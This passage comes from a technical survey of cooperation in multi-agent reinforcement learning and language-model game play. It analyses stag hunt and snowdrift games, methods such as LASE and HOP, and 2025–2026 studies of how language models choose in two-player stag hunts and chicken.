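p* = (P − S − α(T − S)) / (R − T + P − S)

With payoffs of 5, 0, 1 and 1, equal weights (α = 0.5) lower p* from 0.2 to 0.1. If both agents follow the simple learning rule with equal weights, the share of starting points that lead to hare falls from about 11 to 3 percent. With the standard payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, a weight of one third is enough to reduce p* to zero. A lone stag hunter gives up a payoff of 1, but gets credit for a third of the 3 that its partner earns by hunting hare without competition, which is also 1.

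Two agents can learn to hunt together even if only one of them cares about the other's payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of policy-gradient learners in a game with R = 2 and T = P = 1, and varied S, the payoff for hunting alone. Selfish pairs did poorly when a lone hunter lost a lot. Making both agents prosocial helped, and changing just one helped almost as much. If S is −4, for example, a selfish agent does better by hunting only when its partner hunts with a probability above 0.83, while for a prosocial agent the cutoff is 0.42. Once the prosocial agent hunts often enough, its selfish partner earns more by hunting too.

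The results were less encouraging with five agents. When four agents each played only with a fifth at the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt stag. When everyone played with everyone else, making one agent prosocial had little effect. In a game like van Huyck and colleagues' experiment with students, where the lowest effort determined everyone's reward, the agents still coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

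We would expect this from the hunt that succeeds only if everyone takes part. Suppose again that success is worth 5 to each hunter and a hare is worth 1. If the hunters share all rewards equally, one hunter's wasted hunt lowers each hunter's reward by only 1/N. A hunter should therefore take part if the chance that all the others do is at least 1/(5N).

| Hunters (N) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
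| p* with separate rewards | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| p* with equal sharing | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Sharing helps at every size, but each of ten hunters must still expect the others to turn up about two thirds of the time.

Peysakhovich and Lerer found similar results with neural networks in grid games. A single prosocial agent helped more when its partner could easily discover cooperation. In a game where plants gained value as they ripened, one patient agent often left ripe plants for its partner to find, and the partner learned to wait. In the grid stag hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference. The agent being chased usually met the stag alone, so it learned to avoid the stag before its partner could help.

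### Lazy agents

Sharing rewards can also leave an agent with little reason to learn. In the shared snowdrift game, a driver gains 5 by shovelling if nobody else does, and nothing otherwise. If each of the other three shovels 90 percent of the time, the average gain is 5 × 0.1³ = 0.005. The driver's reward also varies with what the others do, and that variation easily hides such a small gain. Researchers call the result the *lazy-agent problem*, in which some agents learn to do the work and the rest collect the group's reward without learning anything useful.

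Kong and colleagues trained agents on the group's total reward in four grid games. These agents did better than all the others in the snowdrift game, Coingame and Cleanup, but poorly in Sequential Stag-Hunt, which they attribute to laziness. An idle driver in the snowdrift game does no harm while someone else is shovelling, but idleness can hurt the group in a hunt that needs more hunters.

The problem was worse because each agent left after its first catch and received no reward from later ones. If four agents share a stag's value of 10 equally, the pair that catches the first stag gets 2.5 each and leaves. The other pair also gets 2.5 each from that hunt, and another 2.5 each when it catches the second stag, so every agent would rather hunt second. Kong and colleagues suggest that the agents waited until the last few steps and then missed their chance. Shared rewards had turned the stag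 hunt into something like a snowdrift game, in which each agent wanted another to go first. Rewarding agents for catches made after they left would remove this incentive to wait, though some agents might still be lazy.

### Envy and guilt

Instead of sharing rewards, Hughes and colleagues gave agents a dislike of unequal ones. Their agents subtract two amounts from their own reward. One is α times the average amount by which others are ahead, which acts like envy. The other is β times the average amount by which the agent is ahead, which acts like guilt. (This α is unrelated to the weight in the previous formula.)

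In the four-driver snowdrift game, envy makes shovelling less attractive. A lone shoveller earns 2 while the other three earn 6, so the shoveller's adjusted payoff is 2 − 4α. If α is above 0.5, this is less than the 0 from leaving the road blocked, and a game that had only greed now has fear as well. Guilt has the opposite effect. A driver who stays in the car while one other shovels gets 6 − 4β/3, which is less than the 4 from helping if β is above 1.5 and there is no envy.

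Hughes and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In Cleanup, guilt led groups of five to clean more, provided enough agents had it, but envy did not help. In Harvest, envy worked better, even when only one of the five agents had it, because the envious agent fined those who took too many apples.

They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In the single-choice snowdrift game, a β this small would barely change anything. In the grid games, however, the agents compare running totals of recent rewards at every step, so a small penalty can add up. The penalty also arrives soon after an agent takes too much, long before the group runs out of apples. The method requires every agent to know what the others have earned.

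### Paying for help

Kong and colleagues' algorithm, LASE (Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy), lets each agent give part of its own reward to others, which leaves the group's total unchanged. Each agent chooses the recipients for itself, and the difficulty is working out who deserves a gift.

To judge a partner, a LASE agent first estimates how much future reward it can expect, given what everyone just did. It then estimates what it could have expected if the partner had acted differently, with everyone else's actions unchanged. To estimate how likely each of the partner's actions was, it converts its own view of the grid into an estimate of the partner's view and predicts the partner's action from that. The baseline for judging the partner is the average expected reward over the partner's possible actions, weighted by these predictions.

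The gift depends on how far the partner's actual action raises the agent's expected future reward above the baseline. Suppose an agent in a group of four expects a future reward of 10 if a partner clears a drift and 4 if it doesn't, and thinks the two equally likely. The baseline is the average, 7. If the partner clears the drift, the agent divides the improvement of 3 by the full range of 6, and then by three, the number of partners, so it gives the partner one sixth of its own current reward. A partner that does worse than the baseline gets nothing.

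Under this rule, if a player in a two-player game expects its partner to cooperate with probability θ and the partner does, the player gives away a share of 1 − θ. The less the player expected cooperation, the more it gives away, and it gives nothing if it was certain the partner would cooperate.

Kong and colleagues used this form to derive learning equations like those above, and found that LASE agents always come to cooperate in the stag hunt and cooperate more than half the time in the snowdrift game. For our two drivers, with payoffs of 4, 2, 6 and 0, the equations give an odd result in which one driver ends up shovelling every time and the other half the time, unless they start out exactly alike. The driver that always shovels gets no gifts, because its help is no longer a surprise. It earns 2 on average and its partner earns 6, the same as if the partner never shovelled.

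The stag hunt result also has a gap. If a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, the formula for a hare hunter's gift divides zero by zero. If we take the gift to be zero, LASE leaves the cutoff p* unchanged. LASE lowers p* only if a hare hunter benefits when the partner hunts stag, as in the standard game, where T is 3 and P is 1.

### What LASE achieved

In the grid games, each LASE agent learned with its own neural networks, and Kong and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. LASE came close to the highest possible total reward in both Sequential Stag-Hunt and the Sequential Snowdrift Game. The maximum in Sequential Stag-Hunt is 20, for two stags worth 10 each. In the Sequential Snowdrift Game it is 120, because each of the six drifts gives the four agents 24 in total, minus 4 for the removal.

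Gifts probably had little to do with the stag hunt result. The average gifting weight was only 0.07, compared with 0.35 in Cleanup. A hare is worth 1 whatever the other agents do, and a stag is worth ten times as much, so even selfish agents have good reason to hunt stags once they know how.

Cleanup is a better test because selfish agents earned almost nothing in it. When Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent with three selfish learners, its gifts led one of the three to start cleaning. An agent trained to maximise the group's reward raised the total by a similar amount when it replaced the LASE agent, but it did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing. With three partners that followed fixed rules, the LASE agent gave most to the one that always cleaned and least to the one that only picked apples.

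Predicting partners' actions mattered less than the design suggests. Kong and colleagues also tried a version that assumed every action was equally likely. It learned somewhat more slowly and gave away more, with an average weight of 0.46 in Cleanup, but performed only slightly worse.

They then doubled the number of agents to eight and enlarged the maps. The comparison includes agents that get a bonus for influencing others' actions, and LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn what rewards to offer and the rewards do not come out of the giver's own. These are the groups' total rewards:

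| Method | Snowdrift, 8 agents | Cleanup, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
| LASE | 232.6 | 56.5 |
| Inequity aversion | 227.8 | 20.8 |
| Bonus for social influence | 207.5 | 3.5 |
| Selfish learning (A2C) | 135.0 | 0.1 |
| LIO | 20.3 | 1.3 |

In the snowdrift game, LASE agents earned about 2 percent more than inequity-averse agents. Kong and colleagues don't report how much these totals varied between runs, so the difference may be due to chance. LASE's lead over selfish agents is much larger, but selfish agents still earned far more in this game than in Cleanup. An agent that removes a drift gains 2 immediately, whereas an agent that cleans the river has to walk to the orchard before it can benefit.

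Kong and colleagues list the changes to the map, the number of drifts and the length of the game, but do not say whether the reward changed, so it is also unclear how close 232.6 is to the maximum total. If each of the twelve drifts still gave every agent 6, the maximum would be 12 × (48 − 4) = 528, and LASE would have reached 44 percent of it. If the total benefit from a drift stayed at 24, now divided among eight agents, the maximum would be 240, and LASE would have reached 97 percent.

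## Adapting to unfamiliar partners

An agent can learn a good response to its training partners and still do badly with new ones. The stag hunt and the snowdrift game are useful for testing this because their payoff curves cross, so the best response depends on how many of the others cooperate.

### Where a fixed habit fails

In Markov Snowdrift, never removing a drift is the best strategy when the three partners remove them all, but it earns nothing when they remove none. In the one-stag hunt, always hunting stag is best when the three partners also hunt stag, but it earns nothing when they all hunt hare.

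A single round of a prisoner's dilemma can't test whether an agent adapts to its partners, because always defecting is the best response to every group, even for an agent that can't tell the groups apart. A repeated game can test this, because the best reply can depend on the partner. In Skyrms's repeated game, the best reply is to cooperate with a trigger player and to defect against a constant defector.

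Researchers often call the problem of working with strangers *ad hoc teamwork*. Du and colleagues find the name misleading because it suggests a shared goal, and strangers may have different ones. An agent in a mixed-motive game has to cooperate with partners who reciprocate without letting others exploit it. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that most studies of ad hoc teamwork have varied only the teammates' style of play.

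### Inferring a partner's goal

Huang and colleagues designed HOP (Hierarchical Opponent modeling and Planning), an algorithm for this problem. *Opponent modelling* means predicting what other agents, including potential allies, will do. A HOP agent estimates each partner's goal, predicts how the partner would pursue it, and searches for a good reply.

In the stag hunt, each partner has two possible goals, stag and hare, and the agent's *belief* is the probability it gives to each. A neural network, trained on moves from earlier episodes, predicts how likely each move is for a stag hunter and for a hare hunter. After every move, the agent updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each goal by the likelihood of that move under the goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

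Suppose the agent gives a partner a 0.8 chance of hunting stag, and the partner steps towards a hare. If the network gives this step a probability of 0.1 for a stag hunter and 0.6 for a hare hunter, the new belief in stag is:

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4

A second such step lowers the belief to 0.1, and a third to 0.02. If all three partners move this way, hunting the stag is still the better choice after two steps but not after three, judging roughly by the cutoff of about 0.07 from the single-choice game.

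These updates begin afresh in each episode, so the agent also needs a starting belief. HOP calculates it from earlier episodes:

new starting belief = α × old starting belief + (1 − α) × (1 if the partner pursued that goal last time, otherwise 0)

Huang and colleagues set α to 0.95 for play with new partners. A starting belief of 0.8 that partners will hunt stag then falls to 0.76 after one episode of hare hunting, and to half its starting value after about 14 such episodes. A smaller α would make the belief adapt faster but also swing more after an unusual episode.

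The goals in Markov Snowdrift are more complicated. A partner may be idle or may remove between one and six drifts in an episode, and HOP keeps a probability for each possibility. Each drift is also a separate subgoal, so HOP can infer which drift a partner is heading for.

### Choosing a reply

A HOP agent is still uncertain about its partners' goals, so it plans for several possible combinations of them. At each step of the stag hunt, it samples eight sets of goals for its three partners according to its beliefs. In one set, for example, one partner might be hunting stag and the other two hare.

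For each draw, the agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and explores the promising ones further. The network that predicts moves for each goal controls the simulated partners. The search therefore branches only on the agent's own six actions, instead of the 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations four agents can produce at each step. HOP averages the estimated value of each action over the eight draws and chooses actions with higher values more often. A second network learns from these searches to suggest good moves and estimate future rewards, which helps guide later searches.

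The beliefs don't have to be exact. Huang and colleagues derive a condition for choosing correctly in a two-player, single-choice game, which amounts to the estimated probability of cooperation being on the same side of p* as the true one. With payoffs of 5, 0, 1 and 1, p* is 0.2, so an agent that estimates a 30 percent chance of its partner hunting stag would still choose correctly if the true chance were 60 percent.

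### Playing with copies

Huang and colleagues first trained each algorithm in self-play, in groups of four. They compared HOP with six others:

- A3C, a standard method that maximises an agent's own reward
- Prosocial A3C, whose agents share their rewards equally
- LOLA, which allows for the partners' next learning step
- Social influence, which adds a bonus for affecting what others do
- PR2, which predicts how partners would react to each action
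- Direct-OM, a version of HOP that predicts partners' actions without inferring goals

With one stag, only HOP, direct-OM and prosocial A3C learned to hunt it. A3C and the social-influence agents mainly hunted hares, and LOLA agents switched between the two. Huang and colleagues left PR2 out of the stag hunts because it couldn't handle agents leaving the game after a catch. With two stags, every remaining algorithm learned to hunt stag, and HOP and A3C got the highest rewards. HOP also got the highest reward in Markov Snowdrift, followed by prosocial A3C, whose agents had trouble deciding which of them should remove the last drift.

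HOP agents sometimes split up between two stags without communicating. In one example, three agents stood near one stag and the fourth was alone near the other. One of the three crossed the grid to join the fourth, and each of the four earned 5. If the three had stayed together, they would have earned 3.33 each.

In another example, one agent was entitled to a share three times as large as any partner's. The other two moved back and forth until the first agent went the wrong way, then caught a stag without it. Huang and colleagues call such behaviour emergent social intelligence. These examples are individual episodes from a modified game with no early ending, and they don't show how often HOP agents behave this way.

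### Playing with strangers

For the main test, Huang and colleagues put one agent with three identical partners for 2,400 steps, enough for at least 80 episodes of the stag hunt or 48 of Markov Snowdrift. They measured the agent's average reward over the last 600 steps. The partners used LOLA, A3C, prosocial A3C, random actions, or hand-written rules for always cooperating or always defecting. Algorithms that could learn were allowed to keep learning during the test. The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

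The table gives HOP's normalised score, where 1 matches the long-trained reference agent, followed in brackets by the best score of any rival:

| Three partners | One stag | Two stags | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 0.97 (0.85) | 0.97 (0.95) | 0.78 (0.74) |
| A3C | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.39 (0.35) |
| Prosocial A3C | 0.93 (0.79) | 0.88 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.58) |
| Random actions | 0.96 (0.91) | 0.78 (0.75) | 0.44 (0.38) |
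| Always cooperate | 0.74 (0.56) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.48 (0.67) |
| Always defect | 0.51 (1.00) | 0.36 (0.31) | 0.55 (0.38) |

Huang and colleagues report that HOP did best in 83 percent of the pairings with one stag, 100 percent with two stags, and 83 percent in Markov Snowdrift. They allow for the margin of error, so several algorithms can count as best in the same pairing. For example, HOP counts as best with A3C partners and one stag, even though it scored 0.80 ± 0.15 and the social-influence agent scored 0.95 ± 0.04. Without that allowance, HOP had or shared the highest average score in 15 of the 18 pairings.

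HOP was therefore the most adaptable of these algorithms, though it sometimes scored poorly. It came first with three hare hunters in the two-stag game, but its score was only 0.36.

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of HOP and tested it again with two stags. Without the updates between episodes, its score with constant hare hunters fell from 0.36 to 0.31. Without the updates within episodes, its score with random partners fell from 0.78 to 0.65, because past episodes are little help in predicting what a random partner will do next. The differences with other partners were mostly small. Direct-OM, which does not infer goals, scored 0.62 with random partners and 0.74 with prosocial A3C, compared with HOP's 0.78 and 0.88.

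### When a habit beats inference

HOP lost by the widest margin in the one-stag game with three hare hunters, where it scored 0.51 and selfish A3C scored 1.00. A3C had already learned to hunt hare in self-play, so it didn't need to adapt to these partners. The same behavior gave A3C a score of only 0.31 with three stag hunters, where HOP scored 0.74.

HOP, by contrast, began by expecting its new partners to hunt stag, because its self-play partners usually had. Huang and colleagues show that this false belief weakened over time, but it probably doesn't explain the whole defeat. With α at 0.95, even a starting belief of 1 would fall below the rough cutoff of 0.07 after about 50 episodes of hare hunting, which take at most 1,500 steps. Scoring began at step 1,800.

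Another possible cause is the randomness in HOP's choices. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(5Q), where Q is the action's estimated value, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5 percent. If a hare worth 1 is three steps away after a correct step and five steps away after a wrong one, the two actions have values of 0.86 and 0.77, so the agent is only about 1.5 times as likely to take the correct step. For a stag share worth 5, the difference in value is five times as large, and the agent is about 8 times as likely to take the correct step. HOP may therefore take wrong steps much more often when hunting hares than when hunting stags. This calculation assumes that HOP averages values over its draws, as Huang and colleagues say. Their printed formula adds the values up instead, which would make the choices less random.

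In Markov Snowdrift, HOP scored 0.48 with three partners that always removed drifts, and direct-OM scored 0.67. The best response is to do nothing, so the hand-written defector would have scored 1.00. The way HOP defines goals may explain why it did unnecessary work. When several agents compete to remove six drifts, a willing partner may remove only two because the other agents remove the rest. HOP then records that partner's goal as removing two. In a later episode, HOP may clear the remaining drifts itself because it expects the partner to stop after two.

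The formula for updating this goal during an episode could make the problem worse. Suppose the agent thinks a partner is equally likely to remove no drifts or three. Once the partner has removed one, the agent should be certain that it will remove another, but the printed formula still gives a probability of only 0.5. Huang and colleagues did not test whether either problem caused the low score.

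A habit can also work well because it keeps an agent from changing its mind. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, tested this with planners similar to HOP in a larger stag hunt. Some groups reconsidered their targets at every step. Others planned once, at the start, and then pursued their chosen targets whatever happened. Catching a stag took four hunters, and a hare was worth 1. These are the groups' normalised payoffs:

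| Each hunter's share of a stag | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan at every step | 0.607 | 0.716 |
| Plan once | 0.510 | 0.782 |

With the larger prize, agents that planned only once did better. Huang, Ling and colleagues suggest that agents that keep reconsidering overreact to chance movements and abandon hunts that would have succeeded, and that commitment makes agents more predictable to their partners. But if every agent in a group plans only once, none of them watches the others after the first step, so predictability can't have helped. With the smaller prize, the loss from pursuing a hopeless hunt apparently outweighed the benefit of persistence.

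Committed agents can also change what their partners should do. In a large population playing the stag hunt with a cutoff of 0.2, the rest will learn to hunt stag if more than 20 percent always do. But in a snowdrift population that settles at half shovelling, if 30 percent always shovel, the others shovel less and the total stays at half.

Adding constant stag hunters to groups of planners helped most when a hunt needed five or six agents. When two were enough, adding them lowered the group's payoff, because the planners could already coordinate and the constant stag hunters couldn't switch to better targets.

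### What HOP's tests leave out

HOP needs a person to define the possible goals in each game. This is easy when the only prey are stags and hares, but as the snowdrift goals show, even a reasonable definition can fail to separate what a partner wants from what it has a chance to do. Defining the goals would be harder still in a game like Cleanup, where an agent may clean, eat or do some of each.

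The six types of partner are also a small sample. Three came from the algorithms in the comparison, and the other three followed very simple rules. In every test, all three partners were the same type, so a tested agent never faced a mix such as one constant cooperator and two constant defectors. The hand-written partners therefore cover only the two ends of the Schelling diagram, x = 0 and x = 3.

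HOP models what its partners want, but not what they think it wants. A person who sees an agent hesitate near a stag might give up on the hunt, and HOP cannot anticipate this. Huang and colleagues list both this gap and the lack of human partners as limitations.

### Newer approaches

Work from 2025 and 2026 has reduced the need for hand-written goals, but several of the clearest results come from two-player games.

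In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) let agents infer a partner's behaviour directly from the history of play. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half the time with another learning agent and half the time with a random fixed strategy, and were not told which. They learned to adapt within an episode, without any list of goals, and ended up cooperating with each other.

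Weis and colleagues traced this cooperation to mutual extortion. A partner can extort an agent that adapts quickly by making unequal cooperation the agent's best response. When two agents tried to extort each other this way, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that were told their partner's identity, or that trained only with another learner, ended up defecting. Varied training partners are not always enough, however. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that training one agent to respond to a whole population tends to produce a fixed compromise policy.

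*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent meant to change its partner's behaviour as well as respond to it. The agent learns a cooperative policy, meant to raise its partner's welfare, and a hostile one, meant to lower it. It estimates that welfare by evaluating the partner's position as if it were its own. It normally cooperates, but switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps if its partner's actions have harmed it too much.

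In a repeated two-player stag hunt, two agents trained with PPO earned a total of 4 per round. When the new agent replaced one of them, the total rose to about 8, the maximum, even when both agents were still learning.

Morri and colleagues say that a version without the hostile policy is easily exploited, but their results differ between games. In the stag hunt, the always-cooperative agent averaged 2.9 and its PPO partner 3.8. Each player gets 4 when both hunt stag, while a lone stag hunter gets −1 and its partner 3, so these averages imply that the partner hunted stag in about 78 percent of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent averaged 0.7 and its partner 3.7, which implies that the partner cooperated only about a quarter of the time. A player gains by exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, but the stag hunt has no greed, so the agent's low rewards there came from failed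 coordination.

Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players partly for this reason and left larger groups to future work.

Mistakes make it harder to infer a partner's intentions. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026), an agent tries to infer what its partner meant to do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player's intended action sometimes flips by accident. If 10 percent of actions flip, a single defection is more likely accidental than deliberate only if the agent was already more than 90 percent sure that its partner meant to cooperate.

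Inferring intentions helped when the partner copied the agent's previous move. When both players inferred each other's intentions, it helped at a 5 percent error rate, but cooperation collapsed between 10 and 15 percent as each player's suspicion made the other more suspicious. Mahadew and Shock found a smaller advantage in the stag hunt, where the decision depends less on knowing whether a defection was deliberate.

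Two other papers test agents in more complex games. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks up how others behaved in similar situations and uses this to adjust its own network. The paper reports that the agent adapted better than three earlier methods in tests that included games from Melting Pot, though it used only one test scenario for each of the six Melting Pot games. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method for influencing what partners believe. The method improved play in controlled mixed-motive games but was less reliable in games where players have hidden roles.

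Human partners are still hard to replace. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) tested whether language models could stand in for them in a two-player stag hunt on a grid. The study compared the models' choices in 15 positions with those of 30 people and two experts in game theory. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model's agreement with the experts was 0.60, while the 30 people's was 0.07. An agent that adapts well to such a model may therefore be adapting to an expert's idea of good play. Telling the models to be cautious or bold made their choices vary more like people's, but the models did not fully reproduce people's ability to change their approach during a game.

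## Language models in two-player stag hunts and snowdrift games

The learning agents described so far practised one game many times. A language model can play a game it has never practised, because researchers can describe the situation in words and ask for a choice. But language models are also trained on a great deal of writing about game theory, so a good choice might come from working out the best response or from recognising a famous example.

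Three studies from 2026 tested language models on two-player stag hunts. Two of them also tested chicken, which has the same payoff ordering as the snowdrift game.

### Advice in dangerous situations

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, including 317 stag hunts and 379 games of chicken. They had GPT-5.1 turn the suitable risks from a public list of AI risks into two-player games. The stag hunts are about things such as adopting a safe practice, and the games of chicken are about brinkmanship.

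Each story has two versions, one from each player's point of view, and describes in words rather than numbers how good each of the four outcomes would be. A model read the two versions separately and recommended an action for each player, and the two recommendations determined the outcome. The main results are therefore from self-play, although the stories don't specify who is advising the other player.

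Across all six types of game in the collection, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61 percent of the time. In chicken, both players swerved 77 percent of the time. In the stag hunt, both chose the risky cooperative action only 57 percent of the time. These are the figures for some of the models, with "stag" for the risky action and "hare" for the safe one:

| Model | Both stag | Both hare | Mismatch or unusable answer | Both swerve (chicken) |
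|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 3% | 12% | 95% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 2% | 13% | 27% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 19% | 11% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 42% | 27% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 30% | 44% | 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 49% | 31% | 40% |
| Average of all 15 | 57% | 19% | 24% | 77% |

Equilibrium analysis alone would suggest the opposite result, since mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt.

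The difference probably arises because the safe action is cooperative in chicken but not in the stag hunt. With the standard payoffs, swerving in chicken and hunting hare in the stag hunt each guarantee at least 1, while the other action in each game may earn 0. A cautious player will therefore choose the safe action in both games.

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 fit this explanation well. Cobben and colleagues also suggest that the catastrophic result of mutual defection discourages models from defecting in chicken. They classified the written reasoning of four models and found that the aim of preventing a catastrophe appeared most often in that game. But caution doesn't explain the choices of Qwen3 8B, which usually took the risk in both games, or Gemini 3 Flash, which usually cooperated in both.

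The mismatches are a separate failure, in which a model advised one player to take the risk and the other to play safe. DeepSeek V3.2's results were not far from what tossing a coin for each player would produce, which is both stag 25 percent of the time, both hare 25 percent and a mismatch 50 percent. But its answers were fairly stable. When Cobben and colleagues ran a sample of scenarios from all six games five times each, about 90 percent of its results matched the most common result for that scenario. Differences between the two players' versions of the story may therefore have caused many of the mismatches.

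Cobben and colleagues also combined answers from different models, which lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points in the stag hunt but by only 1 point in chicken. Gemini 3 Flash lost 22 points in the stag hunt because many of its new partners chose hare. Self-play results therefore overstate how well a model that tends to choose stag would do with other models.

### Do the payoffs match the names?

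Cobben and colleagues stored numerical payoffs with each story and used a program to check their order. The order was right in all 317 stag hunts and in 378 of the 379 games of chicken. Checking that each story's words convey the same order is harder. Two members of the research team read 30 of the stories, five from each type of game, and agreed on the type for 26.

The correct ordering still leaves a good deal open. The instructions for writing a stag hunt asked for R > P > T > S, so a player who plays safe does slightly worse if the other takes the risk. In Skyrms's version these two payoffs are equal. The change doesn't affect the best responses, but payoffs that follow the instructions can have very different cutoff beliefs:

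| R | S | T | P | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0.78 |

Cobben and colleagues describe the safe equilibrium as risk dominant, but this is true only in the second example. A model's recommendation to hunt hare may therefore be sensible in one story and too cautious in another, and the overall rate of 57 percent doesn't distinguish between these cases.

In chicken, the best outcome is hard to define. Mutual swerving alone has the highest total payoff in 61 percent of the scenarios. In another 33 percent, it ties with the outcome in which only one driver swerves, as in Doebeli and Hauert's snowdrift game, where 2R equals T + S. In the remaining 6 percent, the total is higher when only one driver swerves. The table above avoids this problem by counting only the cases in which both drivers swerve.

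### Telling models how similar they are

Two copies of the same model are likely to reason alike, and they might cooperate better if they knew this. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this by telling models that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The prompt also said that the other agent had received the same information.

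Each model saw the payoffs as points, with the neutral labels A0 and A1 for the actions, and had instructions to maximise its own total. It answered with a probability for each action. Kundu and colleagues collected ten answers for every condition. Five models played the stag hunt and chicken: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. These were the payoffs:

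| Game | R | S | T | P | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Chicken | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 | 0.9 |

Both games match their names. As before, a player should hunt stag above the cutoff belief p* but swerve below it.

With no mention of similarity, the models hunted stag at high rates. A high similarity score could therefore raise the rate only a little, but a low one reduced it. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted most strongly. It hunted stag less often at every score below 80 percent than with no score, but still at least half the time.

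We can explain the general pattern with the cutoff belief. Suppose a model treats the similarity score, b, as the chance that its partner will make the same choice. Otherwise the partner decides independently and hunts stag with probability q. If the model hunts stag, the chance that its partner does too is b + (1 − b)q, and stag is the better choice when:

b + (1 − b)q > 0.6

If the model thinks an independent partner would always hunt hare (q = 0), it should hunt stag only when the similarity score is above 60 percent. If it thinks such a partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare (q = 0.5), a score above 20 percent is enough. If q is above 0.6, it should hunt stag even when the score is low.

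Kundu and colleagues read some of the models' explanations from the prisoner's dilemma and found that the models often reasoned this way. The models usually assumed that a partner who didn't copy them would play the rational strategy. This assumption determines q in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rational strategy is to defect, but not in a stag hunt, which has two equilibria.

This account does not explain all the results. Under the formula, a score of 70 percent should be enough to choose stag even with q = 0, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was more cautious than that. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of stag hunting did not rise steadily with similarity, and Kundu and colleagues could not explain why.

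They also defined a new kind of equilibrium, in which a player considering a change of strategy expects the partner to make the same change with probability b. Under this definition, mutual stag hunting is stable at every level of similarity b. Mutual hare hunting is stable only up to b = 0.6, because a player who switches to stag expects a payoff of 5b, compared with 3 for continuing to hunt hare.

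The limit of 0.6 equals the cutoff belief p* here only because a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does. In general, the limit is (P − S)/(R − S). With the standard payoffs of R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, the limit would be 0.25 and p* would be 0.5.

Similarity matters for different reasons in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates because the partner is similar must treat its own choice as evidence of the partner's choice, which is a controversial way to make decisions. In the stag hunt, a player only has to form an ordinary belief about the partner, since someone inclined to hunt stag can reasonably expect a like-minded person to share that inclination.

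In chicken, most of the models began close to the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver swerves 90 percent of the time. Mentioning almost any similarity score made most of them swerve every time. A low score could be enough because the penalty for a crash is so large. If the other driver independently swerves 90 percent of the time, swerving and going straight both earn an average of −0.1. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the other driver copies the choice, swerving earns an average of −0.09 and going straight earns −1.09.

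A score of 0 percent had the opposite effect on Gemini 3 Flash, which swerved 70 percent of the time, and on Gemma 4 31B, which never swerved. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models expect a completely different driver to do the opposite of what they do, which would make going straight safe. But the other driver sees the same score, so two copies of Gemma 4 31B that reasoned this way would crash and lose 10 points each.

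### Changing the rules

Researchers can also try to improve cooperation by changing the game around the choice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four kinds of *mechanism*:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one.
- **Reputation:** players change partners but can see how each new partner behaved before.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know in advance what the mediator will do.
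- **Contracts:** players can agree to pay each other depending on what they do.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. As in the similarity study, they instructed each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games in the prompts.

The main tests used four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish players should defect. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from full defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 with no mechanism. Repetition raised this to 0.59, mediation to 0.70 and contracts to 0.80. Reputation raised it to only 0.32, or 0.23 in the version that gave more information.

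Tewolde and colleagues used the stag hunt as a check on these results. They report that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly had trouble finding and playing the better equilibrium. Every mechanism except contracts solved the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models, which have to propose, vote on and accept a contract before they can act.

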